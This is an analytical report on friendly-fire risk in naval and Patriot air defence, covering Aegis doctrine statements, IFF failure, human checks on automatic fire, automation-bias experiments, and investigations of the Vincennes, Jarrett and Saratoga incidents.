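With IFF down, the narrower limits spare about 18 more friendly aircraft per 100 tracks than the wider limits do, but miss about half a missile more. To prefer the wider limits, a captain would have to regard one missed missile as worse than firing on 37 friendly aircraft. With IFF working, and assuming that the limits exclude the same proportions, the narrower limits spare only 0.9 of an aircraft for the same half missile. That is fewer than two aircraft for each missed missile, which could endanger a destroyer's crew of about 300. A captain could reasonably choose the wider limits while IFF works and the narrower ones when it fails. The crew therefore needs to have both versions ready and to know promptly when IFF has failed.

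The crew must deal with any missile that the statement misses, and it can handle two by hand if it sees them in time. The narrow limits miss an average of 0.59 missiles out of five. If the misses are independent, the crew would face two or fewer about 99 percent of the time. But missiles in one attack are often of the same type and fly the same way, so an altitude limit that excludes one may exclude them all. The average would then reflect many attacks with no misses and a few with five.

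Narrowing a rule also differs from making it stricter. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people and machines tell two kinds of object apart, measures how well they do so with a number called d′, where higher values are better. It equals z(H) − z(A), where H is the fraction of threats that an observer or rule correctly identifies, A is the fraction of friends it mistakes for threats, and z converts a fraction into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the example, d′ is 4.4 with IFF working, 2.9 after it fails and 3.5 with the narrower limits.

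If the captain could only apply a stricter threshold to the same weakened evidence, d′ would stay at 2.9, and cutting friendly matches back to 1 percent would leave the statement covering about 72 percent of missiles. The narrower limits in the example still cover 88 percent because they use a difference in altitude, which the IFF failure doesn't affect. They would lose that advantage against a missile flying at the same height as the friendly jets.

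### What a human check can add

One remedy is to use Auto SM and have a person approve each shot. Whether this helps depends on what the person knows that the computer doesn't. The chance that both make the same mistake is the chance that the computer is wrong multiplied by the chance that the person is wrong when the computer is wrong. The person's error rate in those cases can be much higher than their ordinary error rate.

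After the IFF failure, 19 friendly aircraft match the statement. If an officer who can speak to the pilots or has an accurate list of returning flights rejects 80 percent of the wrong engagements, fewer than four friendly aircraft remain in danger. An officer who has only the console sees 19 fast, inbound, unknown tracks with no IFF reply. If this officer rejects 10 percent of them, about 17 aircraft remain in danger. A second officer looking at the same console would change little.

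The check also takes time. At 35 seconds each, an officer would need 14 minutes to go through the example's 24 or so matching tracks. Under a heavy attack the officer has to shorten the check, and the evidence that takes longest to get, such as a radio reply, is also the most independent of the screen.

Auto SM still has an advantage because an officer who knows that IFF is down can stop treating the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy for the rest of the day, while the rule in a doctrine statement stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

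### Tests of naval officers and their displays

Experiments on how officers make these decisions began in earnest after USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. The US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) and built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. Researchers varied the participants' workload and the ambiguity of the contacts, then recorded each person's actions. Some tests used individuals or a captain paired with a tactical action officer, and most of the training experiments used teams of three or five.

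The baseline tests put officers in busy coastal waters during a peacekeeping mission, where a contact might easily be harmless. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reported that existing displays served experienced decision makers poorly. The team built a prototype with new displays designed around two ways people reach such decisions, by recognising a familiar pattern or by trying to build an explanation that accounts for all the evidence. In later tests, both the displays and the team training improved performance under stress.

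The second kind of support is the most relevant to friendly fire, because an officer who asks which explanation fits a fast, silent, descending track has to consider a friendly jet with a broken transponder as well as an enemy missile. A display that sets out the evidence for each could make this check better and perhaps quicker, but it can't make up for a radio call that nobody has made.

TADMUS also showed how hard it is to reproduce combat pressure. In one of its team-training experiments, training clearly changed how teams performed, but the researchers found no conclusive effect from the level of stress they imposed. Stress may matter less than people suppose, but it is at least as likely that the volunteers, who were at workstations and in no danger, felt little of it.

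### Dividing the tracks between crew and computer

The Dutch researchers Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft warned in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (2009) that information can overwhelm the small crews of highly automated ships in busy periods, and that in quiet periods the crews may not follow events closely enough to step in when needed. Adaptive automation is meant to address both problems by giving the computer more work as the crew's workload rises and returning it to the crew as the workload falls.

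The design divides work by track. In the four-missile example, the crew might keep two missiles and the computer take the others, instead of the whole ship going from manual to automatic. Aegis can make a similar split between types of threat by giving each doctrine statement its own setting, but the Dutch system can change the split as the situation develops. de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, set out four levels:

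- Advice: the computer works out its own view of a track, and the operator can look it up.
- Consent: the computer also compares its view with the operator's and points out differences.
- Veto: the computer acts and alerts the operator, who can intervene.
- System: the computer takes over the task entirely.

Veto is the level closest to Auto-Special. At every level, the computer keeps its own assessment of each track separate from the operator's, so disagreements are visible. An officer who has labelled a track hostile would see that the computer has labelled it friendly, and could check again. This is more useful than a single shared label, which hides the disagreement. But both assessments rely on the same sensors, and a broken transponder can make both wrong.

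Either the operator or the system also has to decide when the computer should take over. According to de Greef and Arciszewski, an overloaded operator is likely to neglect the extra job of asking for help. Heart rate and other bodily signals lag behind the workload, and measuring performance alone can miss the strain because people can keep performing well by trying harder. They therefore combined measures of the operator's performance with an estimate of the load based on the number and complexity of tracks.

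They added a separate safeguard based on distance. The computer takes over if the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a set range, or has not identified a track by the "identification safety range". For the missiles in the time calculation, the last useful moment to fire is 20 seconds before impact, at 6 kilometres. The crew could decide on two missiles, and the computer would fire on the other two when they reached that range. Waiting until then gives the crew as much time as possible to decide, but leaves no time for a second shot. It also makes correct identification critical again, because the computer would fire on a friendly fighter wrongly labelled hostile if it came within the same range.

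*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) describes the trial of the design, in which eight naval officers worked in a realistic command environment, and reports an overall efficiency gain of 60 percent with no negative side effects. This is good evidence that a flexible division of work can help trained officers, but weak evidence about fratricide. An error that occurs once in a hundred engagements could easily fail to appear in a trial with eight people, and a gain in efficiency doesn't show whether the officers would have fired on friendly forces less often.

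### Tests of identification aids

The Canadian researchers Bryant and Smith measured shots at friends directly, though with infantry instead of ships. For *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011), they adapted a commercial video game so that 24 volunteers could guard a checkpoint as simulated soldiers walked into view one at a time. The volunteers had to shoot enemies and spare friends, telling them apart by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the rifle was aimed.

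Each volunteer did the task under three conditions: without help, with an IFF device on the rifle, and with a hand-held map. The IFF device showed a blue light when the target was a friend and stayed dark otherwise. The map showed friendly soldiers as blue dots, much as Link 16 shows friendly aircraft to a ship. Both aids significantly reduced shots at friends and increased correct shots at enemies, with no significant difference between the two.

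In the second experiment, the researchers made the map less reliable. They tested another 24 people and discarded one person's results for poor overall performance. When the blue dots lagged 10 seconds behind the soldiers' real positions, the volunteers still hit more than 90 percent of enemies but shot at significantly more friends. Telling them about the delay made no significant difference. They leaned towards shooting whether or not they knew about the delay.

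A likely explanation is that people treated an empty spot on the map as a sign of an enemy, even when they knew the map was out of date. A missing IFF reply can lead to the same mistake. The warned condition always came after the unwarned one, so habit may have contributed to the errors. Fatigue doesn't explain them, because performance recovered in a final round with live data.

A ten-second delay matters more at sea than at a checkpoint, because a jet flying at 450 knots covers 2.3 kilometres in that time, enough for a ship's radar to show it well away from its reported position. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a warning about poor Link 16 data would be enough to protect the aircraft, so a crew may need a firmer measure, such as deactivating a statement that relies on the link.

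Some aids can show people how reliable they are. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarised three experiments on such aids from a wider Canadian project. People relied on an aid according to how much they trusted it, but their trust did not always match its real reliability. They told friends from enemies better when a graphic degraded visibly as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the main display included the reliability information than when it was shown separately.

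*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It compared making an automated aid more transparent with giving people feedback meant to correct their trust in it. Transparency had benefits, but the feedback did not help people use the aid more accurately, nor did it add to those benefits. For a ship, this favours marking doubtful data on the track itself over general reminders not to trust the computer too much. Nobody has shown that transparency also helps an air-defence crew under attack.

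### Tests of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It could defeat the human check in Auto SM even if the officer had good independent evidence. Investigators have linked it to Patriot crews, and two large experiments have since tested it in aircraft identification tasks.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. They taught participants to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether the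 advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. They switched more in the harder rounds and when the adviser had reportedly undergone extensive testing. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for people with a little knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers attribute the higher rate among people with a little knowledge to overconfidence, because they may think they understand a system without knowing its limits.

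Switching answers is sometimes right, since good advice should change a wrong answer. The participants also had good reason to be unsure of themselves, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and guessing would give 2.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when people defer to a machine than about how often a trained operator would accept a bad identification.

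For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a participant could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent.

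Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the civilians barely responded to that description. Both results suggest that training can reduce automation bias.

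The results do not show which part of the cadets' background caused their results to differ from the civilians'. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and came from one country instead of nine. The statistical adjustment accounts for the practice scores but cannot separate the effect of military training from the effects of other differences between the groups.

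The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this probably does not measure distrust. The number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. About half the advice was correct and most people kept their first answer, so this way of counting would by itself produce a figure close to 45 percent in both groups.

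Whether a ship's crew forms its own judgement before seeing the computer's may matter more than any of these percentages. Participants in both experiments judged for themselves before they saw the advice, but an officer using Aegis usually sees the computer's label from the start and may never form a separate opinion. The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time. Crews have less reason to check a computer that is nearly always right, and an earlier review of the research, which Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point study, found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems.

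In an experiment with sixty teams, each made up of one person and two software agents, experienced operators accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations. In research on aviators, compliance with automated advice rose with workload. If both findings hold at sea, experience would help a crew resist bad recommendations, but the workload of a saturation attack would make that harder.

The error that matters most in Auto-Special is one of omission, in which a person fails to stop the computer before it fires on a friend. None of these results covers that kind of error, and Kahn and colleagues note that their West Point experiment could not measure it. An 8 percent rate of following wrong advice measures errors of commission, in which a person acts on something false, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a supervisor is to miss a bad automatic engagement.

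### Machine-learning aids

A machine-learning aid finds patterns in past examples, and could in principle combine many weak clues that no captain would think to write into a doctrine statement. There is little public evidence on such aids in naval air defence, and the military systems that have attracted most attention work on a longer timescale. According to Kahn and colleagues, US forces made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran. The system uses machine learning and computer vision to help find targets. It brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, whereas a crew facing the missiles in the time calculation has 70 seconds.

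Software that learns from officers' own decisions suits a combat information center. Cognitive Shadow, a software toolkit, uses machine learning to model an expert's pattern of decisions and can warn a person whose choice departs from it. Such a tool might catch a tired officer's failure to notice an IFF reply. It would help less when no reply arrives. If experts usually treat fast, silent, inbound tracks as hostile, a model trained on their decisions would not warn an officer who mistakes a friendly jet for an enemy for the same reasons.

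A model that identifies tracks directly would need examples of missile attacks on warships and of friendly aircraft returning damaged, off their planned route and with dead transponders. Real records of both are rare. Developers can simulate them, but the model then learns the simulation's assumptions about how friendly aircraft and missiles fly. A learned model also lacks the readable list of conditions in a doctrine statement, which lets a captain see which ones protect a friendly fighter. It would be safer to use the model in an advisory role, where a conflicting identification prompts a second look, than as the condition that releases a missile.

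### From the laboratory to a ship at war

The most important difference between these experiments and combat is the mix of friends and enemies. In the Canadian checkpoint experiments, every path had one friend and one enemy. Around a carrier, nearly all aircraft may be friendly for weeks. A crew that has seen hundreds of friends might expect the next track to be friendly too, or might change its expectations abruptly after the first missile. Error rates measured with equal numbers of friends and enemies don't show which will happen.

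Most of the participants were also not air-defence crews. The largest experiment used members of the public and still pictures, and the checkpoint volunteers included students and laboratory staff. They saw one object at a time and risked nothing by hesitating. The Canadian researchers stressed the urgency of killing enemies in their instructions because people in earlier trials had been too reluctant to shoot. Sailors who expect a missile to hit their ship don't need that encouragement. The TADMUS and Dutch work used naval officers in more realistic settings, but it mainly tested displays and the division of work.

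No public experiment appears to test doctrine statements directly. Calfee's simulation models a similar setting but uses assumed values. A direct test would run a ship's actual statements against many friendly tracks, with some of the IFF replies and Link 16 reports removed, and count how often a friendly track matched. It would then repeat the count with missile tracks to show how many missiles each added limit would exclude. The Navy may have done this in secret.

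Such a test would need to be large. If none of n independent friendly tracks matches, the true match rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Three hundred friendly tracks without a match would therefore support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of friends match, the figure in the identification example. But at that rate, the chance that at least one of 95 friendly aircraft would match was 62 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a match rate of no more than about one friend in 9,500, and showing that would take roughly 28,000 friendly tracks without a match. A few weeks of watching local air traffic with the key at red would probably not provide that many, especially with the transponders off.

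## What earlier accident investigations at sea found

Accidents are far too rare to provide a count like that, but the investigations that follow them show how real engagements went wrong, sometimes second by second. Three well-documented cases each had a different cause.

| Cause | Ship that fired | Setting | Ship or aircraft hit | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew misidentified the target | USS Vincennes, 1988 | People worked the engagement by hand | Iranian airliner, 290 killed | Checking spoken reports against the console |
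| Gun fired on an object that apparently met its criteria | USS Jarrett, 1991 | Phalanx gun in automatic mode | USS Missouri, no casualties | Keeping friendly ships out of the line of fire |
| Crew mistook an exercise for a real attack | USS Saratoga, 1992 | People worked the engagement by hand | Turkish destroyer Muavenet, five killed | Briefing the crew and using agreed wording |

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

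The Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iran Air flight on 3 July 1988. The people killed were civilians, so the case is not fratricide, but it shaped how later Aegis crews worked. The ship's data tapes also let investigators compare the computer's data with what the crew believed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines his findings with reviews by General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

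The captain, Will Rogers, had reasons to expect an attack. After an Iraqi jet hit USS Stark in 1987, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around 4 July. When Flight 655 took off from there, 27 minutes late, Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. While the airliner was in the air, one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on target, which threw books and equipment around the combat information center.

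The radar detected the Airbus at 47 nautical miles. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as a standing order required for every track from Iran. About three minutes later, sailors were calling it an F-14. Rogers told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Vincennes sent five warnings on a military channel and four on the civil distress channel. The pilot, busy with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress channel, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

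Rogers held fire at 20 miles, then turned the firing key a little over a minute later. Two missiles launched after 17 seconds and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that. By then the computer's record and the crew's account were far apart:

| Evidence | What the computer recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Only a civil-type reply, Mode 3 code 6760 | A military reply, Mode 2 code 1100, linked to Iranian F-14s |
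| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending in the last minute |
| Speed | Rising to about 385 knots | Rising, and 445 knots in the ship's later report |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the centre line that airliners usually followed |

People carried out this engagement manually. The tapes show that in the last minute before launch, the officer at the anti-air warfare console pressed the wrong buttons and repeatedly got a prompt to select a weapon. The cruiser's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode but set to "hold fire".

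The military IFF code probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The IFF equipment did not follow the track automatically, so it remained set to receive replies from near the airfield. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, and a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. The computer never attached the military code to the airliner's track. A petty officer queried the aircraft again and got only the civil-type reply, but it remained labelled as an F-14.

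The altitude error is harder to explain. Aegis could not show altitude on the large screens in front of the captain, so someone had to read it from a console and say it aloud. Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the same petty officer reported over the internal circuit that it was descending. Fogarty suggested the petty officer might have read out the range, which really was falling, instead of the altitude. Navy medical specialists thought the crew might have unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected, an effect the specialists called "scenario fulfillment".

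Three other sailors also reported a descent, but Crowe was not sure they had reached that view independently. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the spoken reports without looking at the console directly ahead, which showed the correct altitude. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew but faulted that officer for not verifying the information.

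Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* repeats one version of a later explanation, in which Rogers asked about track 4474, the airliner's first number, after the computer had reassigned it to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The answer he received correctly described the jet instead of the airliner.

The official timeline partly fits this account. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, which was later renumbered 4131, the number used by the frigate USS Sides. Another ship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes called up that track for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. The cruiser later reported a speed of 445 knots. But the computer dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator viewed it, before the altitude reports to the captain went wrong. The reused number might explain the reported speed,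 but does not explain why a petty officer kept reporting a descent as the aircraft came within 11 miles.

The reviewers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that either the IFF or the altitude error decided the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" track closing on the ship and not answering. Fogarty thought Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's information.

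If Crowe was right, better displays alone would not have saved the airliner, because the standing order had put the burden of proof on every aircraft leaving Iran. Crist said Central Command would have that order corrected.

The crew of Sides, about 18 miles away, reached a different conclusion about the same aircraft. One officer noted it was at 11,000 feet with no military radar emissions and judged it no threat to the ship. Two sailors recalled identifying it as a regular Iranian passenger flight. One said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember it. The crew's task was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards Sides and Sides was not in the gun battle. But their judgement shows that people, as well as the computer, could identify the aircraft correctly.

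Rogers's decision to wait gave the crew more than a minute of extra time, but the information reaching him got worse during it. A shorter firing range also delays the decision to fire, but this protects a friendly aircraft only if someone uses the time to check the aircraft's identity.

Fogarty recommended changes to the equipment and the crew's organisation:

- giving the large screens an option to show altitude
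- making the IFF equipment follow the selected track
- strengthening the role of the officer at the anti-air warfare console
- training crews against targets that fly like airliners

Crowe also suggested that the screens could show whether a contact was climbing or descending. These 1988 recommendations do not show which changes the Navy made, but it did start the TADMUS research programme. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Army's Patriot accidents, told Scharre that Navy leaders responsible for Aegis were "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes. Scharre wrote in 2018 that no similar incident had occurred in nearly thirty years.

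### Would doctrine statements have spared the airliner?

Scharre argues in *Army of None* that more automation might have helped on Vincennes. The airliner was on a commercial route and answering IFF, so "Well-crafted Aegis doctrine should not have fired." Scharre also says an Iranian F-14 took off close to the airliner and the crew confused the two. The U.S. Department of Defense timeline instead records a C-130 transport taking off at about the time of the missile launch. Scharre's argument about automation does not depend on the F-14, and it can be tested against the recorded flight data.

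The first Auto-Special statement in the earlier worked example covers tracks below 5,000 feet at ranges of 3 to 15 miles. The Airbus was at about 11,000 feet when it came within 15 miles, so the computer would not have fired. The crew's mistakes would have made no difference, because the computer uses the altitude measured by radar, not spoken reports. Any statement written for sea-skimming missiles would also have excluded the airliner because of its altitude.

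A statement written for attacking aircraft could easily have failed. Suppose it covered inbound tracks at any altitude, within 15 miles and above 300 knots, that were labelled unknown or assumed enemy. The Airbus met all of those conditions. The captain could have added exemptions, but an attacker could have exploited each of them:

- Civil IFF reply: Iranian military aircraft had been seen using every unencrypted mode, including the one that airliners use.
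- Position in an airway: airways covered at least half of the Gulf, and military aircraft sometimes followed them.
- Climbing flight: this would have protected airliners leaving Bandar Abbas but not those descending to land, and Crowe noted that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack from nine miles.

It would have been safer to exempt only aircraft that were sending a civil code, staying in the airway and climbing. That exemption would still have covered Flight 655, but an attacker would have had to meet all three conditions while flying towards the ship. Somebody would have had to think of combining them before the ship reached the Gulf.

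The cruiser's doctrine statements give Scharre some support. The identification statement that could label a track "assumed enemy" applied only above 55,000 feet and at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The Airbus flew at a third of the minimum speed and a quarter of the minimum height. The hostile label came from an operator following the standing order, so a firing statement that used the label as a condition would have repeated the human error.

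Another of the ship's statements was supposed to alert the crew to inbound air tracks between 15 and 30 miles. The airliner flew through that range, yet the investigation records that no target triggered an alert statement during the engagement. The statement may have had further conditions, or it may not have been active, but an outsider who read only the printed conditions would have predicted an alert.

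Scharre's argument is therefore sound for narrow statements aimed at missiles, but it is close to circular for broad statements aimed at aircraft, because such a statement counts as well-crafted only if its author foresaw a delayed airliner leaving a military airfield during a battle. The computer's data could also have helped without automatic fire. A display like the one in the Dutch experiments, which shows when the computer and the operator disagree, might have shown the civil IFF reply next to the F-14 label before anyone turned the key.

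### USS Jarrett and the battleship Missouri

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles off its port side. Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile from the shore, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. During the engagement, Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly Fire Incident Descriptions*, Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff.

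Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four of the 20-millimetre rounds hit the battleship. One went through thin metal and a guest cabin, while the others left dents. Nobody was hurt.

The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst later, during a false alarm. Smoke from an oil well led another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, to warn that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri fired chaff that fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it. The War Zone reports that the gun had not fired during the real attack because the missile was out of range.

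The Defense Department's document deals mainly with soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium ammunition and is not an accident investigation. Its details of the damage come from one officer's memory. The War Zone's account describes the sequence of events more specifically. If it is correct, the gun did not fire during the only real attack but fired when there was no missile. This is the worst case in the earlier calculation, in which an automatic rule is left active with no threats present.

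Both accounts say that the gun was in automatic mode and fired at chaff. The Defense Department calls the burst an "anomaly", which could mean a malfunction. But chaff is designed to look like a real object on radar, and Phalanx selects targets by their motion alone, so the chaff probably met the gun's criteria. Neither account gives the speed or path that the gun measured, so a malfunction remains possible.

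Missouri was in the line of fire, but the gun never selected the battleship as a target, so better identification would not have protected it. A no-fire sector for the gun could have, or a hold on automatic fire while a friendly ship was that close. Either measure would have left Jarrett without its last defence against a missile coming from Missouri's direction.

Phalanx has an effective range of about one nautical mile in Calfee's model, but its rounds damaged a ship two to three miles away. The gun can therefore harm friendly forces beyond the range at which it can stop a missile, and a crew that considers only its effective range will underestimate the danger. The Defense Department's account mentions no change in procedure afterwards.

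Waiting for a missile before switching the gun to automatic is also risky. The attack on USS Stark in 1987 killed 37 sailors. The ship's captain said that its defences were working but that nobody knew of a missile until a lookout saw it, which left only a few seconds to respond. The crew was still switching the Phalanx gun from manual to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

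### USS Saratoga and the destroyer Muavenet

In October 1992, the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga took part in a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean. The Turkish destroyer Muavenet was to act as one of the carrier's opponents from midnight. An officer in the carrier's combat direction center, its equivalent of a combat information center, planned a simulated missile attack on three opposing ships about three miles away. The Naval Safety Command's summary of the Navy's court of inquiry describes how the simulation led to an actual missile launch.

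The officer did not make sure that the missile operators knew about the exercise. Just after 23:30, a supervisor woke two sailors who slept beside the launcher, then sent two more to the combat direction center and told them to hurry. One of the second pair took over the console that passed targets to the launcher, with no headset at first and no briefing. The tactical action officer gave the instruction to "take" the three ships, using a term for a real engagement.

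The operator then asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles, and the tactical action officer gave it. The operator and the launcher crew had learned that this order came only before live firing, but neither the tactical action officer nor the ship's weapons coordinator understood that.

A sailor at the launcher asked the console operator, "Is this the real thing?" The launcher crew could speak only to the console operator over the communications system, and he already believed that the attack was real. He said yes without checking with the officers. A member of the launcher crew then moved the switches from "inhibit" to "arm". Jets were taking off from the deck above, which made the situation seem more real.

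Shortly after midnight, the tactical action officer gave what was meant to be a simulated order to fire, and the launcher crew fired two missiles. They hit Muavenet's bridge 17 seconds later, killing five people, including the commanding officer, and seriously injuring 13. When the console operator reported the launch, an officer replied that it was "all an exercise".

The missiles hit one of the ships the crew had designated, so neither a faulty track nor an automatic setting explains the accident. The launcher had a physical safeguard, much like the fire inhibit switch on an Aegis ship, but it failed because the sailor who controlled it believed a false report. An Aegis crew testing its doctrine statements with the key at red faces a similar risk, because the test is safe only while everyone who might turn the key knows it is a test.

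Inspections had not revealed the weakness, and one inspector had ranked Saratoga's combat direction center first among the carriers he had seen. But the ship had no checklist for exercises in which nobody was supposed to fire, and its own instructions left the targeting console unmanned although higher orders required a watch there. An operator who had been on watch all evening would have known about the exercise. Five years earlier, one of Saratoga's jets had shot down a US Air Force aircraft in another exercise. That accident also involved unchecked assumptions and informal communication.

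The court recommended standard wording for real and simulated firings, a checklist for each, and equipment that would let the officers in charge veto a launch. It also recommended that sailors repeat orders back to the person who gave them. The Navy has since upgraded the hardware and introduced standard terms and checklists, according to the Naval Safety Command. But sailors still pass orders by voice from one circuit to another, and the same problems still cause near misses.

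### How much three accidents can show

Three cases cannot show which cause is most common. Even in a random sample, one automatic accident in three would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent, at 95 percent confidence. These three are not a random sample, because fatal accidents are much more likely to lead to a detailed public report. They also leave out other known cases of friendly fire from ships. The British destroyer HMS Cardiff shot down a British Army helicopter in 1982, and the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft in 1996.

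The public record has gaps even for Vincennes, the best-documented case. The Pentagon blacked out some of the conditions in the ship's doctrine statements. Its first public version of the report also omitted the finding that the cruiser had entered Iranian waters during the gun battle, though a fuller release later restored it. The ship did not record what Rogers and the officer advising him called up on their displays, so investigators had to rely on their memories. The investigators also belonged to the same military as the crew they were investigating.

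The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of engagements that went right. In the month before the shootdown, U.S. ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, though the region had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. The figures count warnings but don't show how often crews came close to firing or correctly decided against it. The Naval Safety Command likewise gives no number for the near misses it mentions.

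The amount of time ships spend in automatic modes is also missing. None of the three accidents involved Auto-Special, but captains like Galluch may go months without activating any weapons statement. A setting that crews rarely use will produce few accidents even if it is dangerous. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft and ships that came within range while each setting was active, which no public source gives.

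## Patriot and Aegis compared

No navy has published such figures, but the US Army's experience with Patriot in 2003 comes close. Patriot is a land-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Like Aegis, it combines a radar, a computer that classifies tracks, and missiles that the computer can launch automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a US fighter attacked a Patriot battery. Official reports also give the number of coalition flights, which allows a rough estimate of the risk.

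### How the Army came to rely on automatic fire

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and its automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless an operator stops it. Kahn and colleagues match the semi-automatic mode to Auto SM on Aegis and the automatic mode to Auto-Special.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a Cold War system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have flown that high. Patriot works much lower, where a track is far more likely to be ambiguous. Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

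When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. The Army later upgraded the system to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but nobody was hurt, and the Army was confident after the war. It then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. According to Kahn and colleagues, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance by 2002.

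Hawley had warned against this course in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the war, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley himself thinks specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but not when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

### Three incidents in eleven days

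The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". Its public summary does not give any individual battery's mode, so the table also draws on Hawley, Scharre and the British inquiry.

| Date in 2003 | Aircraft | Patriot's mode | Who or what fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | British Tornado, two killed | Probably semi-automatic for this type of target | The Patriot crew |
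| About 24 March | US F-16, nobody hurt | Not public | The F-16's pilot, at the battery |
| 2 April | US F/A-18, one killed | Automatic for ballistic missiles | The computer, once a launcher was ready |

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest account of the Tornado. The jet was returning to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired.

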